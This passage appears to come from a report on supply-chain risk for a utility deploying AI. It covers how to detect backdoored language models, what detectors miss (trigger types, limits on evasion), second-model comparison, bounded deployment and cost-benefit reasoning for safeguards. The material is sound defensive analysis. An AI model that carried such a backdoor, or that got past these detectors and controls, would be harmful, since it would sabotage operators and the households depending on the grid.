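Part of the benefit comes from the delay itself, because somebody else may discover the attack in the meantime. A seven-day wait would have kept out the malicious versions of LiteLLM in March and of Microsoft's Agent Framework in November, which were each available for less than an hour. It would not have stopped the malicious NPM packages that went unreported for about three years. An operator that waits seven days also gets security fixes a week late, so it needs a faster route for urgent ones.

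The cost in staff time depends on how often the supplier issues updates. Suppose an engineer takes two days to test each update, at $600 a day. Testing monthly updates then costs $14,400 a year for one application, while testing two updates a year costs $2,400. This safeguard is therefore cheaper for the control-room machine, which the utility updates only twice a year, than for an office tool that changes every month.

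Ordinary testing finds poor performance much more reliably than it finds backdoors. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) compared two ways of testing six models that contained backdoors. Repeating the same prompt set off a backdoor in 1 of 120 combinations of prompt and model, while feeding each output back in as the next input set one off in 23 of 120. The loop takes few resources and doesn't need access to the weights, but it still missed the backdoor in most combinations, and in one of the six models neither method found anything.

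### Supplier audits and contract terms

Several safeguards are available only to whoever builds the model, so an operator has to ask for them. The Coalition for Secure AI divides the supply chain into data, models, applications and infrastructure, and its list of risks and safeguards is a useful source of questions:

| Part | What can go wrong | What to ask the supplier for |
|---|---|---|
| Data | An attacker plants text on web pages that a developer later collects for training | A list of sources with version numbers and hashes |
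| Model | Someone alters the weights in storage between two stages of training | Signed copies from each stage, with a check before the next stage begins |
| Application | A reference document contains hidden instructions to reveal private data | Filters on inputs and outputs, and a profile of the software's normal activity |
| Infrastructure | Badly set permissions let an insider change stored files | Strict limits on access, and logs that make tampering evident |

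The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners suggest putting security requirements into the contract, including the right to audit, limits on training with the customer's data, and a clear division of responsibilities. They also want suppliers to report incidents as soon as they discover them, which lets the operator disconnect a compromised product sooner.

A lighter demand is that the supplier know what is in its product and be able to answer questions about it. Friedman and Leiserson point to the payment card industry's security standard, which already requires an inventory of custom software and the third-party components in it. A bank that knows the standard could extend the requirement to models and datasets. But the customer has to take the supplier's word that the inventory exists and is good enough, although contract law gives some protection if the terms are clear.

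An audit can show that a supplier controls access to its servers and checks its sources, which makes the access step harder for an attacker. It can't show that the weights are clean, because a supplier can't report an attack it hasn't noticed. There are no good figures for how much audits reduce compromises. Audits take specialist time on both sides, and a small water company may have too little bargaining power to get one at all. It might do better to share the cost with the supplier's other customers.

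### Tests for backdoors

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a programme on detecting backdoors directly, which the US intelligence community's research agency launched in 2019. One approach looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights. It is quick, but it works much less well on large models. The other starts from the bad behaviour and searches backwards for an input that triggers it. This approach was arguably more successful, but it takes a lot of computing. Reese and colleagues regard traditional detection methods as infeasible for large language models because there are too many possible inputs.

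Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that avoids much of this search. Language models memorise some of their training data, and Microsoft's researchers found that a model with a backdoor tends to leak the poisoned examples when they prompt it with the special markers that normally frame a conversation. The scanner collects these fragments, picks out possible trigger phrases, and measures how each one changes the model's internal attention and the randomness of its output. It runs the model without training it, which keeps the amount of computation modest. However, it needs the weights, so it can't test a model that a vendor keeps on its own servers.

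A different test suits an operator that already trusts a model and receives updates to it. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) used a program to summarise on one page how an update had changed a small model's weights. A language model then read the page and a short statement of the update's intended purpose, and looked for any other change that mattered for security. The backdoor made the small model write code that sent its requests to the wrong internet address.

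The figures for Microsoft's scanner in this table come from *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*:

| Test | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged | Size of the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | 36 of 41 (88%) | 0 of 13 | 270 million to 14 billion parameters |
| Bulut's summary of the weights | 40 of 47 (85%) | 7 of 320 (2.2%) | 270 million parameters |

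Microsoft's scanner was tested on only 13 clean models, so its actual false alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. Bulut's rate is much better established, but only for one small model.

When backdoors are rare, even a low false alarm rate means that most alarms are false. Suppose 1 update in 1,000 contains a backdoor like Bulut's. The test would flag about 22 of the clean updates and have an 85% chance of flagging the bad one, so only about 1 alarm in 27 would be real. An alarm is a reason to investigate, which the operator has to pay for. If the test raises no alarm, the chance of a backdoor falls from 0.1% to about 0.015%, a large improvement for a cheap test.

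The improvement applies only to backdoors the test can find. Bulut's test missed all 12 updates that changed a single character of the address and all 48 backdoors in adapters, small add-on files that many suppliers use to customise a model. A simpler comparison, which ran the old and new models on six example tasks and listed the words that had become more likely, found 41 of those 48. It also found 46 of the 47 backdoors in the main experiment, so an operator that can run both models should start with it. Both methods test only what an update changes, so neither would reveal a backdoor that was already in the trusted model.

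Microsoft's scanner has a similar limit. Microsoft says it works best when a fixed phrase triggers a fixed response. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter, with no fixed phrase. Of 512 texts the model generated without a prompt, only one had anything to do with the backdoor. An attacker could use this kind of trigger to sabotage a control room, such as a pattern of alarms that occurs in storms.

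A detector's false alarm rate may not apply to another supplier's models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports that its detector flagged two of six clean models because those two had been trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. A correction removed both false alarms. But an operator often doesn't know how its supplier trained a model, so it can't tell whether a published false alarm rate applies.

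Bulut did not test the detector against an attacker who knows how it works and tries to evade it, which is the kind of attacker the utility worries about most. If the test caught 85% of the backdoors that would otherwise get past the utility's checks, the likelihood of harm from a targeted attack would fall from 0.5% to about 0.08%, well within the limit. Nobody has shown that it would catch that many, so the utility should not count the full reduction.

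If a test finds a backdoor, the operator should usually replace the model. Reese and colleagues describe complete removal as an unsolved problem, because defenders cannot be certain that nothing is left. They also found that models can pick up similar weaknesses by accident, for instance by learning to associate cows with grass, so a positive test doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the model.

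### A second model from another source

An operator can run two models on the same problem and compare the answers. If an attacker has compromised only one model, the answers should differ when the trigger appears, and a person can investigate. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners think the extra complexity and resources may make this impractical in lower-risk situations, which include the use of the meeting summariser.

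How much the second model helps depends on how separate it is. Suppose each model has a 1% yearly chance of compromise. If the two chances are independent, the chance that both are compromised in the same year is

1% × 1% = 0.01%

Two models from different vendors may still learn from the same poisoned web pages, run on the same software library or derive from the same earlier model. If each has a 1% chance of being compromised and one compromise in ten affects both, the chance that both are compromised is about 0.1%, ten times higher than if they were independent. Buying from two vendors isn't enough to make the models independent. The operator needs both models' bills of materials to find out what they share.

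The second model roughly doubles the cost of running the system, and settling disagreements takes staff time. If the assistant makes 200 recommendations a day and two models without backdoors disagree on 5% of them, staff have ten disagreements to settle each day, some of them during a storm. If staff get used to ignoring disagreements, the operator has paid for a second model and gained little. There are no good figures for how often such a comparison catches a real backdoor.

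### Costs paid once and costs paid again

These costs don't all grow with the number of applications. An isolated test machine can serve the whole organisation, whereas every application needs its own tests. If F is the yearly cost of everything the applications share, v the cost that each one adds, and n the number of applications, then

cost per application = F / n + v

Suppose a test machine and the specialist who runs it cost $60,000 a year, and each application adds $5,000 of testing. The cost per application is $65,000 if there is only one and $7,400 if there are 25.

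| Mostly paid once | Paid again for each application |
|---|---|
| A rule on file formats | Tests of how the application behaves |
| A register of approved models and their hashes | Limits on the application's outputs |
| A scanner and an isolated test machine | A second model |
| An audit of a supplier that several applications use | Staff time to confirm recommendations and practise the fallback |

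Sharing also lets a minor use benefit from safeguards bought for a critical one. The utility's meeting summariser runs on the same model file as the control-room assistant, so the hash check and backdoor tests cover it at almost no extra cost. An operator that prices safeguards one application at a time may wrongly reject a shared safeguard because no single application justifies its full cost.

A shared safeguard can also fail everywhere at once. If the scanner misses a malicious file, the file passes the check for all 25 applications. An attacker who takes over the scanner, as LiteLLM believes happened in March, may reach every system it checks.

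### Safeguards that limit the harm

All the measures so far are meant to keep a compromised component out or find it quickly. A second group of safeguards limits what such a component can do once it has got in.

One safeguard is to require a person to confirm each action. If staff spend two minutes on each of 200 recommendations a day, the checks take nearly seven hours, almost a full working day for one person. Human confirmation is impossible where the system has to react in milliseconds.

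Fixed bounds are quicker. A simple program outside the model rejects any output beyond a set limit, whatever the reason for it. In the earlier example, an attacker who switched on 500,000 water heaters at once could add 2 gigawatts of demand. If a separate controller allows only 5% of them to switch in any five minutes, the attacker can add at most 100 megawatts in that period, which gives staff time to intervene. However, a legitimate instruction to all the heaters then takes about an hour and 40 minutes. Bounds also cannot stop an attacker who stays within them, for example by making every load forecast slightly too low.

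Isolation limits what a compromised component can reach. In the earlier estimate, thieves would have only a 10% chance of doing harm on the control-room machine, compared with 80% on an office computer, mainly because the control-room machine has no route to the internet. But isolation also means that the utility's staff have to carry updates in by hand and the assistant can't consult outside information such as live weather reports. A model that runs on a vendor's servers would stop working if it were cut off in this way.

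An independent fallback, such as the ordinary alarm display with written switching procedures, reduces how long harm lasts once somebody notices a problem. Thapa and colleagues argue that operators of critical infrastructure should measure the whole time from the first unsafe behaviour until staff have contained it. Suppose staff take 10 minutes to notice the problem, 15 to decide what to do and 5 to switch over. A faster switch could then save at most 5 of the 30 minutes, and making it clearer who can decide might save more. The utility can time each stage in a drill. The main costs are keeping the older equipment working and giving staff enough practice to use it.

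### Bounded deployment

Thapa and colleagues call a design that combines these measures "bounded deployment". The operator restricts the AI system's authority, its connections and how far harm could spread if it goes wrong. The system gets only the permissions its job requires, uses other tools through an intermediary that can refuse requests, and runs in isolation from systems it doesn't need. Staff approve important actions and can reverse them. Thapa and colleagues recommend this design as the default for high-risk, safety-critical or irreversible actions.

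Restricting what a model may do, unlike detection, doesn't require the operator to recognise the attack. The restriction applies equally to poisoned and clean models, whereas a scanner has to tell them apart, and a skilled attacker will try to make them look the same. Thapa and colleagues similarly note that signatures and bills of materials can establish where a component came from but not whether it behaves safely. The restriction must be outside the model, because a compromised model cannot be relied on to enforce its own limits.

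For the utility's assistant, a bounded deployment might give the model a read-only copy of the alarms and no connection to the switches. Separate switching software would block any command to energise a line with an open work permit, whoever sent it. An attacker with full control of the model could still write a persuasive recommendation, but could not energise a line a crew was working on unless the permit records were also wrong.

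The evidence for bounded deployment comes from reasoning and from experience with other kinds of system. Thapa and colleagues reviewed the literature and did not measure how much harm bounded deployment prevents. They list it among the things researchers still need to develop for critical infrastructure.

### Reviewers who approve by habit

The weakest part of a bounded deployment is often the person who approves the actions. Thapa and colleagues warn of automation bias, in which people rely too much on an automated system and fail to intervene when it is wrong. A reliable assistant makes this worse, because if 999 of its 1,000 recommendations are sound, staff who check carefully will almost always find nothing wrong and may gradually stop checking.

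The utility's estimate depends heavily on this. Its figure of 0.5% for a targeted attack assumed that a compromised assistant would do the intended harm half the time. Suppose that happens whenever staff approve the bad recommendation, so the assumption is that they reject half of them. The yearly likelihood then varies with how often they do so:

| Bad recommendations that staff reject | Yearly likelihood of harm |
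|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| 50% | 0.5% |
| 83% | 0.17% |
| 90% | 0.1% |

To meet the limit by this route alone, staff would have to reject at least 83% of bad recommendations. The utility can test this with the training exercise described earlier. By the 3/n rule of thumb, staff would have to reject 18 out of 18 false recommendations for the utility to be reasonably confident that their rejection rate is at least 83%.

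The false recommendations have to look routine, because an attacker would choose ones that do. An instruction to switch off the whole city would test very little. The exercise should also resemble a busy night, with many alarms and little time, since people who know they are taking a test in a quiet room probably check more carefully than usual.

If staff do badly, telling them to be more careful is unlikely to help for long. The utility could ask them to read the alarms and write down what they would do before they see the assistant's recommendation. This gives them something to compare the recommendation with, but it loses some of the speed the utility wanted from the assistant. The utility could also stop asking staff to confirm trivial actions, so that requests for approval are rare enough to get attention.

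## How to decide what to mitigate and what to accept

An operator that knows roughly what each safeguard removes and costs can choose among them with two tests. Under the cost test, a safeguard is worth buying if the expected loss it removes is greater than its cost:

p₀ × C₀ − p₁ × C₁ > cost of the safeguard

Here p₀ and C₀ are the yearly likelihood of a compromise and the loss from it before the operator adds the safeguard, and p₁ and C₁ are the same quantities afterwards. The limit test is met if the expected loss that remains with all chosen safeguards in place is no greater than T, the most the organisation will accept from one application in a year.

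Both tests have a basis in NIST's *Prioritizing Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (2025), which calls for responses that are cost-effective and that keep residual risk within the organisation's appetite and tolerance. The tests can conflict, because a safeguard may cost more than it saves and still be the only way to bring residual risk below the limit. The operator then has to pay for the safeguard or give up that use of AI.

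Costs and losses have to cover the same period. In one of NIST's fictional examples, a company has a 10% chance each year of losing communications in a natural disaster, which would cost it $1.5 million. The expected loss is $150,000 a year, and burying the cables would cost $250,000. If burying them removed the whole risk, it would cost more than the expected loss over one year but less than the expected loss over two. NIST considers it a reasonable use of capital because the company pays once and the protection lasts.

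### One model in three applications

Suppose the utility uses one outside model for asset health monitoring, load forecasting and energy dispatch. All the figures that follow are invented. A compromise is most likely in dispatch, where an attacker can do the most damage. The utility tolerates an expected loss of $100,000 a year from each application.

| | Monitoring | Forecasting | Dispatch |
|---|---|---|---|
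| Yearly likelihood of a compromise | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| Loss from a compromise | $0.2 million | $3 million | $60 million |
| Expected loss per year | $2,000 | $60,000 | $2.4 million |
| After signature checks | $1,200 | $36,000 | $1.44 million |
| After tests of each update | Not bought | Not bought | $720,000 |
| After an independent fallback | Not bought | Not bought | $144,000 |
| After staff confirm each dispatch | Not bought | Not bought | $36,000 |

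Signature checks cost $6,000 a year and remove 40% of the expected loss in each application, for a total of $984,800. All three applications run on the same file, so the utility would save nothing by leaving monitoring out, even though an equal one-third share of the cost would be $2,000 and the checks remove only $800 of monitoring's expected loss.

Testing each update costs $60,000 a year per application and halves the remaining risk. It would remove $600 of risk for monitoring, $18,000 for forecasting and $720,000 for dispatch, so testing is worth its cost only for dispatch.

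An independent fallback costs $400,000 a year and cuts the loss from a compromise by 80%. For dispatch, that lowers the loss from $60 million to $12 million. The expected annual loss would fall by $960 for monitoring, $28,800 for forecasting and $576,000 for dispatch, so the fallback again passes the cost test only for dispatch.

The utility therefore uses only signature checks for monitoring and forecasting, and accepts expected losses of $1,200 and $36,000, both below the limit. Treating every application alike would have added tests and a fallback to these two, at a cost of $920,000 a year, and removed at most $37,200 in expected losses.

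Dispatch now has every safeguard that pays for itself, but its expected loss is still $144,000 a year, which is over the limit. The utility could require a member of staff to confirm each dispatch. This would slow the system down and reduce its yearly benefit by $150,000, but it would cut the average loss from a compromise from $12 million to $3 million and the expected loss to $36,000 a year. Confirmation reduces the expected loss by only $108,000, so it fails the cost test by $42,000 a year. The utility still needs it to bring dispatch within the limit.

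The British ALARP test would also require confirmation, to the extent that the loss includes harm to people. Confirmation costs about 1.4 times its benefit (150/108), which is not grossly disproportionate, since the lowest rule of thumb that HSE reports is a factor of 2.

### Checking the whole package

The value of a safeguard depends on which others are in place, so the utility should reassess the safeguards it has already bought. With the fallback and confirmation both working, the update tests for dispatch are no longer worth their cost. Without the tests, the likelihood of a compromise would be 2.4% and the loss $3 million, an expected loss of $72,000. The tests would reduce the expected loss by $36,000 a year but cost $60,000.

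The tests seem worth the extra $24,000 because they leave more margin for error, even though the $72,000 without them is also within the limit. With the tests, the true likelihood could be 2.8 times the estimate before dispatch exceeded the limit, compared with only 1.4 times without them. The larger margin nearly covers an error of a factor of three.

Confirmation can't replace the fallback, because even if it cut the expected loss by three-quarters on its own, $180,000 would remain. The utility would have missed these relationships between the safeguards if it had considered each one only once, in the order they were proposed.

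It should also add up the expected losses from the three applications, because one compromised model could affect them all. Expected losses can be summed even when they share a cause, so the total is $1,200 + $36,000 + $36,000, or $73,200. That would also meet a limit of $100,000 for the shared model. The sum would be too low if one failure made another worse, for example if a false forecast led staff to confirm a bad dispatch.

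### The 37% rule

The best-known answer to how large a security budget can be justified comes from Gordon and Loeb's *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002). They assume that each extra dollar of spending reduces the likelihood of a breach by less than the dollar before it. A firm should then keep spending until the next dollar reduces expected loss by only a dollar.

*Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a later explanation of the model, gives the example of a manufacturer with data worth $100 million and a 20% chance of a breach, so its expected loss is $20 million. The first $1 million of extra security reduces the expected loss by $10 million, the second by $3.3 million, the third by $1.7 million and the fourth by $1 million. The firm stops there, having spent 20% of the original expected loss.

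Gordon and Loeb showed that, for two broad families of formulas linking spending to risk, the best amount never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. In one of the families, the expected loss E falls exponentially with spending z:

remaining loss = E × e^(−kz)

where k measures how effective the spending is. The next dollar saves exactly a dollar when kE × e^(−kz) = 1. Solving for z and dividing by E gives the best spending as a share of the expected loss:

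z / E = ln(kE) / (kE)

This share is largest when kE = e, where it equals 1/e. It falls if security spending is less effective than that, because less of it is worth buying, and also if it is more effective, because the firm needs less of it. At the maximum, the firm spends 37% of the expected loss on security and still bears another 37% as residual risk. The ceiling is often lower, and for one version of the other family it is 25%.

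The result depends on several assumptions. The firm is risk-neutral, so it cares only about the average loss. It makes one decision about one threat, already has some security in place, and can spend in small amounts. Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses and say the model is not intended for national or public assets, which seems to rule out much of what a utility does with AI in its control room. They also don't model a single investment that protects several sets of information with related risks, as the utility's signature checks do. The model also holds the likelihood and the loss constant. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) extends it to attacks that arrive in clusters.

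Gordon and Loeb left open whether the 37% ceiling holds for every formula that meets their conditions. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson showed that it does not, by constructing cases that meet those conditions but where the optimal spending approaches 50% of the expected loss. After relaxing one technical condition, about how smoothly the risk falls, Willemson found cases where it approaches 100%.

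These cases involve a threat that a firm can remove almost completely for a fixed sum. If $90,000 would remove an expected loss of $100,000, and each dollar reduces that loss by nearly as much as the one before, the firm should spend the full $90,000. Willemson also cites earlier counterexamples by Hausken, who dropped the assumption that returns always diminish.

Other mathematicians have extended the rule to many more formulas. *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024) reports that one of them, Baryshnikov, proved it in full generality, but Willemson's cases show that this claim is too strong. *Investing in Cybersecurity* more cautiously says that the rule can fail when the assumptions behind these extensions don't hold. Willemson also argues, in *Extending the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, that the original model lacks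 a condition on how the remaining vulnerability depends on the initial vulnerability.

The dispatch example shows why the rule is a poor guide to single purchases. When the utility considers the fallback, the remaining expected loss is $720,000, and the fallback costs 56% of that. A manager who applied the 37% rule would refuse it, although it saves $176,000 a year more than it costs. The rule fails here because the utility must buy the whole fallback or none of it. All the spending on dispatch, including the benefit lost to confirmation, comes to about 26% of the original $2.4 million.

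*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the rule to AI agents and recommends spending no more than a third of the expected harm on controlling them. The paper is right that elaborate review of low-stakes actions wastes money, and the utility reached the same conclusion about monitoring. But the mathematics doesn't support a fixed ceiling of a third. A budget above that level is a reason to check the figures, but not to reject a safeguard that passes the cost test.

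The decision also depends on whose losses the operator counts. *Investing in Cybersecurity* describes a later version of the model that adds the costs a breach imposes on other people. Both it and *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* report that this raises the best spending by at most 37% of those outside losses. Suppose that customers would bear $40 million of the $60 million dispatch loss and the utility the other $20 million. If the utility counted only its own share, the fallback would remove $192,000 of expected losses a year for $400,000, so the utility would reject it and leave its customers exposed.

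### How wrong the estimates can be

The utility's likelihoods are rough, so it should work out how wrong they would have to be to change each decision. For a safeguard that fails the cost test, this is its cost divided by the expected loss it removes. For the fallback, which passes, it is the expected loss removed divided by the cost.

| Decision under the cost test | Expected loss removed | Cost | What would reverse the decision |
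|---|---|---|---|
| No update tests for monitoring | $600 | $60,000 | A true likelihood more than 100 times the estimate |
| No update tests for forecasting | $18,000 | $60,000 | A true likelihood more than 3.3 times the estimate |
| A fallback for dispatch | $576,000 | $400,000 | An estimate more than 1.4 times the true likelihood |

The decision about monitoring holds even if the utility has badly underestimated the likelihood of a compromise. If a compromise were ten times as likely as it thinks, the tests would reduce expected losses by $6,000 a year and still cost $60,000. They would pay for themselves only if somebody compromised the system almost every year.

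The decision about forecasting is less certain, because a figure built from several guesses could easily be wrong by a factor of 3.3. If the true likelihood is more than 2.8 times the estimate, the remaining $36,000 rises above the $100,000 limit, and the utility needs another safeguard even if that safeguard costs more than it saves. The sensible step is to look for something cheaper than a full set of update tests. Comparing each AI forecast with an ordinary statistical one might cost $10,000 a year, and if it halved the risk it would remove $18,000.

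The case for the fallback looks the most fragile, because the fallback costs more than it saves if the true likelihood for dispatch is below about 2.8%, rather than the estimated 4%. But the utility would still need it to meet the limit. At 2.8%, dispatch with neither a fallback nor confirmation would have an expected loss of about $500,000, five times what the utility tolerates. The 4% estimate would have to be more than 7.2 times too high before the utility could meet the limit with neither.

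The same calculation works for the other estimates. When the utility first considers update tests for dispatch, they are worth their cost if they remove at least 4% of the remaining risk. This low threshold is reassuring because ordinary tests are poor at finding backdoors. Having staff confirm instructions brings the risk from dispatch below the limit if they reject at least about 31% of bad ones, assuming that a rejected instruction does no harm. A training exercise could show whether staff reject that many, but the utility should want a higher rate to leave room for other errors.

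An operator can use these results to decide where better evidence is worth gathering. In NIST's communications cable example, a manager asks whether the 10% likelihood is reliable, because a higher figure could make the risk unacceptable, and several experts review it. The utility would gain from a similar review of its forecasting and dispatch estimates, but reviewing the monitoring estimate would waste time, however poor that estimate is.

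### When the right answer is not to deploy

An operator can pass both tests and still lose money, because neither includes the benefit of the AI system. NIST's AI framework asks organisations to determine whether AI is "an appropriate or necessary tool" for the purpose and to weigh its risks, impacts, costs and benefits before deploying it. In the terms used here, deployment is worthwhile only if

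benefit > cost of safeguards + remaining expected loss

The benefit is what the system adds compared with the best alternative, after the ordinary costs of buying and running it. With a third of the cost of the signature checks, monitoring needs a benefit of more than $3,200 a year and forecasting more than $38,000. Dispatch needs much more:

| Yearly cost of using the model for dispatch | |
|---|---|
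| Share of signature checks | $2,000 |
| Update tests | $60,000 |
| Independent fallback | $400,000 |
| Benefit lost to confirmation | $150,000 |
| Remaining expected loss | $36,000 |
| Total | $648,000 |

If the system would bring in $900,000 a year before counting the slowdown from confirmation, the utility gains $252,000 and should deploy it. If it would bring in $615,000, the utility loses $33,000. Dropping the update tests would only cut the loss to $9,000. The team that wants the system may well suggest dropping confirmation instead, which would turn the loss into a $9,000 gain. But dispatch would then be over the limit, so the utility should not deploy the system.

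The utility may also have to keep the model out of dispatch because it can't afford enough safeguards. With a budget of $70,000, it could pay for signature checks and for update tests on dispatch. These remove the most expected loss per dollar, about $164 and $12 respectively, but they would still leave an expected loss of $720,000 from dispatch, which is above the limit. A small budget doesn't justify a higher limit, so the utility should use the model only for monitoring and forecasting until it can afford the remaining safeguards.

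Stewart and colleagues also rate the consequences of doing without AI for several uses. They rate them high for fault detection, because outages may last longer and staff may find a fallen line too late, moderate for outage management and autonomous grid control, and low for predictive maintenance. Autonomous grid control therefore does the most harm if it fails but only moderate harm if a utility never adopts it, so the case for it is fairly weak. Spending on safeguards is easier to justify for fault detection. These ratings are judgements, though, and a utility with good conventional tools would lose less by waiting.

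The utility could also start with a smaller deployment. If the loss is proportional to the number of devices the system controls, a trial on a tenth of them, with only signature checks and update tests, would have an expected loss of $72,000. That is within the limit even without a fallback or confirmation. The trial would let the utility learn how much benefit the system brings before paying for the more expensive safeguards.

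Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, builds a model in which a firm chooses both how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend on security. Wider deployment makes the firm more productive, but it also gives attackers more ways in and more to damage. A more capable AI system increases productivity too. But Choi considers firms whose access controls are weak and which give more capable systems more authority, so a compromise does more harm. Solving the model for the best extent of deployment, α, gives

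α = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ)

where θ is the capability of the AI, μ is how ready the firm is to use it, and λ is how severe the losses are. (The formula holds when λθ is at least 1.) Suppose λ is 4 and μ is 5. The best deployment is then 3 when capability is 1, falls to 2 when capability is 4, and returns to 3 only when capability reaches 9. Better AI can therefore lead a sensible firm to deploy less of it, which Choi calls the deployment paradox.

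The paradox disappears if the firm gives each system only the access its job requires. Choi's result is theoretical, and Choi says the surveys cited in the paper don't establish that capability and authority rise together. It is still a useful warning for a utility whose vendor offers a more capable dispatch model that controls more devices. The utility should repeat the whole calculation, since the upgrade raises the loss as well as the benefit.

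### Rare disasters and attackers who adapt

The main objection to this method is that expected values can mislead when disasters are rare or an attacker responds to the safeguards. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* considers a 2 in 100 million chance of killing 6 billion people, which gives an expected 120 deaths. It argues that because people are normally averse to risk, this gamble is at least as bad as 120 certain deaths and may be much worse.

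The dispatch example has the same problem. The remaining $36,000 a year is an average, and it could describe quite different risks, depending on how the fallback and confirmation fail:

| How the safeguards work | Yearly chance | Loss | Limit under the T/C rule | Limit under the stricter rule (a = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both reduce the harm every time | 1.2% | $3 million | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| The fallback reduces the harm every time, and staff stop three attacks in four | 0.3% | $12 million | 0.83% | 0.21% |
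| The fallback stops four attacks in five, and staff stop three in four of the rest | 0.06% | $60 million | 0.17% | 0.008% |

Every row has an expected loss of $36,000 and meets the T/C rule. But only the first row is acceptable under the stricter rule, which suits the utility with $40 million in reserves.

Risk is hard to estimate when attackers adapt. *Towards a Reconceptualisation of Cyber Risk* (2018) reports that cybersecurity practitioners discuss risk mainly in terms of an intelligent adversary. Drawing on earlier work about terrorism, it calls estimates of probability and consequence in such cases "exceedingly difficult and potentially misleading".

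One alternative is to plan for the worst case. In an example from *Towards a Theory of Quantitative Vulnerability Analysis for Engineering Systems* (2026), a rare catastrophe is so unlikely that it adds less to the expected loss than an ordinary disruption does. When the paper instead applies a common measure for adversaries, which counts only the most harmful outcome, the catastrophe alone determines the result.

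Planning for an adversary can also justify far larger budgets. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) models an attacker who weighs costs and gains as carefully as the defender does. It concludes that the Gordon–Loeb model often recommends too little spending, and that a defender may sensibly spend up to the full loss from a breach rather than only a fraction of the expected loss. For dispatch, the full loss is $60 million.

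These are good reasons to distrust expected value alone, but the worst case alone is no better for choosing safeguards. Signature checks leave the worst case for dispatch at $60 million, so by that measure they achieve nothing, although they remove $960,000 of expected loss for very little money. The worst case is also the same whether a disaster happens once in ten years or once in ten thousand. *Investing in Cybersecurity* acknowledges that estimates of loss and likelihood are imprecise but recommends systematic estimates over ad hoc ones. That seems right as long as the operator makes some corrections.

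The operator should estimate the likelihoods again after choosing safeguards, because attackers may look for an easier route. Suppose attackers give up on dispatch and turn to forecasting, tripling its likelihood of compromise from 1.2% to 3.6%. The expected loss from forecasting would rise from $36,000 to $108,000, which is over the limit, even though the forecasting system itself has not changed.

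Safeguards that reduce the harm should also get extra weight, since they still help if the estimate of likelihood is wrong. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) studies a defender who invests first and an attacker who then responds. Deterring the attacker altogether is worth the money only under certain conditions, but a better response to attacks can improve the outcome even if compromises remain just as frequent. This supports the fallback despite its weak case under the cost test, because the fallback doesn't depend on predicting how often anyone attacks.

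Finally, an operator that needs the stricter rule should apply it to the worst plausible failure instead of the average one. The utility with $40 million in reserves could use a separate controller to enforce a fixed cap on how much power the model may shift at once. The cap would somewhat reduce the system's benefit. But if it kept the worst loss to $20 million, the 0.06% chance in the last row would be within the stricter limit of 0.075%, and the utility could survive the loss.

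## Who may accept the risk, and where acceptance is barred

A utility that counted only its own share of the loss from a dispatch failure would refuse to pay for the independent fallback, and households with no say in the decision would bear most of the extra risk. A disturbance could also spread to neighbouring utilities' lines. So it matters who is entitled to accept a risk, and a regulator may decide that nobody inside the company can accept some risks.

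### How acceptance left the US grid standards

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the US transmission grid, faced this problem in 2008 when it was approving the grid's first mandatory cybersecurity rules, known as the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and enforces the standards under FERC's supervision. Some requirements let a utility skip a step if it documented either compensating measures or "an acceptance of risk".

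In Order No. 706, FERC told NERC to remove the option to accept risk, calling it "an uncontrolled exception from compliance". It also struck out a phrase that let utilities apply the standards using "reasonable business judgment". FERC reasoned that an attack on one system can affect the entire grid, so a company can't decide what counts as compliance based on its own business interests.

Many utilities objected. Some pointed out that nobody can eliminate all risk, and Entergy said senior managers had accepted risks long before the standards existed. Two associations of public power companies gave the example of a poorly tested security patch, which may be more dangerous than the flaw it fixes. A commenter named Brown warned that utilities would keep accepting risks but hide the decisions.

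FERC replied that the impossibility of removing all risk was "beside the point". It said the remaining risk had to be acceptable "from a system-wide perspective", which a single utility was in no position to judge. FERC preferred to widen the technical feasibility exception instead, which a utility could claim if a required step was impossible, unsafe or operationally unreasonable. Utilities therefore still carried residual risk after 2008, but they had to report each exception and get approval from NERC or one of its regional bodies.

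The Troutman Energy Report, a law firm's energy news service, reports that NERC approved the revised standards in May 2009. The process for approving exceptions was slow, and utilities had to apply again whenever they added equipment to an existing exception. In Order No. 919, FERC (2026) agreed to let utilities declare their own exceptions instead, for equipment that can't meet some requirements, such as satellite clocks and door-control panels. The new standards take effect in 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026).

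NERC wanted to monitor these exceptions through ordinary audits. FERC refused and ordered NERC to set clear criteria, require alternative safeguards, collect a report from the utility on every exception, and send FERC the totals each year without publishing any names. Utilities will no longer need permission in advance for an exception.

### Alrich's argument about CIP-013

A later standard, CIP-013, covers the supply chain and has applied since October 2020. Tom Alrich, a consultant on the CIP standards, had heard that at least one of NERC's regional bodies would not let utilities accept risk under it, probably because of Order 706. Alrich (2021) argues in *Accepting risk in CIP-013* that this refusal applies the order to the wrong kind of standard.

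The original CIP requirements prescribed the steps a utility had to take, so accepting the risk meant not complying. A risk-based requirement sets an aim and lets the utility choose the means. Alrich gives malware as an example. The early standards required antivirus software on every critical device, including devices that could not run it. Since 2016, utilities have had to use some method to "deter, detect, or prevent malicious code".

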